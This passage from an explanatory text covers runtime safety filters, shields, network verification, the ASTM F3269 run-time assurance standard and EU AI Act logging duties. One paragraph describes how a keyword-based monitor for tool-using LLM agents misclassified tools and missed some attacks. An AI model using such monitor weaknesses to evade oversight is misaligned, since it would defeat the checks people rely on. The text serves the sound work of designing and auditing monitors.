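| Measured quantity | Is this the temperature that damages the motor? | The casing is at 75°C while the windings are at 95°C |
| Sensor or classifier | How wrong, and how late, can a reading be? | The sensor shows 79°C when the true value is 82°C |
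| Prediction model | Are its forecasts accurate near the limit? | It predicts 79°C and the motor reaches 83°C |
| Fallback | Does it work in every state where the filter might need it? | On the narrow ramp, the motor heats up even when the robot holds still |

A reading can be accurate but late. Suppose the grid car is moving at speed 3 and its filter receives each distance one step late. The filter registers 10 free cells and accepts speed 4, which needs exactly 10 to stop. But the car has already covered 3 of those cells, so it has only 7 left and will hit the wall. Cano Córdoba's thesis extends shields to handle such delays and tests them in a driving simulator. It also checks its car model in a separate experiment before comparing a shield with automatic emergency braking.

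Monitors for software agents often use a classifier in place of a sensor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a program classified tools by keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals was "ack", which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor counted approvals that nobody had given. The program also misclassified some tools that only read data. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 percent without any change to the rules. The corrected keywords still gave exactly the right class for only 47 of 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand.

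The prediction model may be impossible to read. In the worked example of the 2018 safety layer, a neural network put the sensitivity at 0.5, so the layer reduced the first component of the action to 0.4 to keep the signal at its limit of 1.0. If the true sensitivity in that state were 0.7, the signal would reach

$$0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 1.08$$

and exceed the limit. The written limit is the same in both cases, and an auditor who looked through the network's weights would have little hope of spotting the difference.

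An auditor can still test a predictor without reading it, by comparing each forecast with the next measurement. The errors near the limit matter most, and an average over the whole log can hide them. If the error is 0.01 on the 99 percent of steps that are far from the limit and 0.08 on the rest, the average is still only about 0.011. The log can't show whether the filter was right to block an action, because the action was never taken. Checking those decisions requires a simulator or a test track.

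### What a proof can cover

No number of clean trips can establish "never". A proof can, but only for the program or model that it describes.

A monitor is the easiest part to verify. In the replay study, four monitors checked the STAC sessions, including VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 sessions. This is strong evidence that the monitors applied the rules correctly, but the proof doesn't cover the keywords used to decide which tools were risky.

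To prove that a filter works, an engineer also needs a model of the environment. For the grid car's stopping-distance rule, $v(v+1)/2 \le d$, the proof takes one line. After a move that the filter accepted, $d - v$ free cells remain, and

$$d - v \;\ge\; \frac{v(v+1)}{2} - v \;=\; \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

This is the condition for speed $v-1$, so the filter will accept braking at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. A proof about a single step therefore covers the whole drive, for any top speed and any length of road.

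Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to work through the states. With 100 values per dimension, two dimensions give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. Exact methods can handle about six dimensions at most.

A verifier can also analyse the policy network directly. Many networks consist largely of units that output $\max(0,z)$. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. Once the verifier has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and its largest output is easy to find. Take a network with two units that sets a speed:

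$$y = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

Suppose the speed limit is 1.5. When $x$ is below 1, only the first unit can be on, and $y = x$. When $x$ is 1 or more, both units are on and $y = 1$. The speed $y$ therefore never exceeds 1, so the network keeps the limit. A faster method that bounds each unit separately would show only that $y$ is at most 2, which is too loose to prove that the limit is kept.

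Two units have at most four on-off patterns, and 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each, using a method that rules out most patterns without examining them individually. Newer tools can handle larger networks, typically by using rougher bounds or considering a narrower range of inputs.

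A proof like this covers one decision. It shows that for every input in some range, the command stays within the limit, which is what a torque rule requires. To prove "never above 80°C", the verifier also has to combine the network with a model of the motor and track the range of possible temperatures from step to step. If the calculation widens that range by an extra 5 percent at each step, it will be almost 19 times too wide after 60 steps. The proof could then fail even though the robot is safe. An inequality that carries over from one step to the next, like the car's, avoids this problem, but someone has to find it.

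Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) propose verifying the system around the learned component rather than the component itself. Monitors detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a safe alternative, so the component can behave unexpectedly without endangering the aircraft.

### Certifying the monitor instead of the controller

Aviation has a standard for this approach, which engineers call *run-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, was developed by a standards organisation mainly for drones. It lets a designer use a "complex function", such as a learned autopilot, that hasn't met the usual standards for aircraft software. Four other parts do need assurance:

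- An input manager checks the sensor data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor decides whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
- A recovery function can take over and keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on the commands of whichever controller the monitor has selected.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind the standard, which some of them helped to write. They warn that run-time assurance uses certified parts to limit what the complex controller can do but does not certify the controller itself, which people easily misunderstand. The certified parts need the same level of assurance that the controller would have needed, so the approach saves work only if they are easier to verify. That is plausible for a monitor that compares an altitude with a threshold, but much less so for one that relies on a learned critic.

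The ASTM standard uses two boundaries: an outer one that the aircraft must never cross, and an inner one that triggers recovery when crossed. Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres and can descend at 5 metres per second. If detection and switching take 2 seconds, the drone loses 10 metres before recovery begins. If it then takes another 2 seconds to stop the descent at a steady rate, it loses 5 more. The inner boundary therefore has to be at 45 metres or higher. The standard requires the designer to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

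The designer also has to calculate where the protection works. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble, and $D_{R_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ can deal with it, the system's coverage is

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

For example, a parachute that works only above 60 metres and a monitor that is reliable only below 120 metres would together cover flight between 60 and 120 metres. The designer must make sure the system operates only within its coverage. An auditor can therefore ask for the coverage calculation and compare it with the flight logs.

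One example in the standard has no learned component, and the function without assurance is the human pilot. F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then hands control back.

Run-time assurance should suit reinforcement learning well because ASTM intends it to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. An engineer could retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again, as long as the new policy stays within the same coverage. But ASTM's standard isn't itself an approval, and when ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is still drafting ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, with a target publication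 date of 31 December 2026.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require logs from systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these logging duties in July 2026, and none of them applies as of December 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
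|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI that is high-risk because it is, or helps to keep safe, a regulated product under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

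The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces, with annotations, the Act's main provision on logging, which is written in general terms. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the log must help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system after sale. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention approvals, the state before and after an action, or the filter's predictions, so the provider has to decide whether to log them.

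The delivery robot would probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus covers separately. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, based on those in the Act, including the ones on logs. They are to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A learned filter that keeps the robot from hitting pedestrians would seem to qualify, but a program that only optimises its delivery times would not.

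The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short for the statistical tests. A robot that makes ten trips a day completes about 1,800 in that time, but 2,995 are needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The organisation would have to keep the logs for about ten months, or combine logs from several robots that run the same policy in similar conditions.
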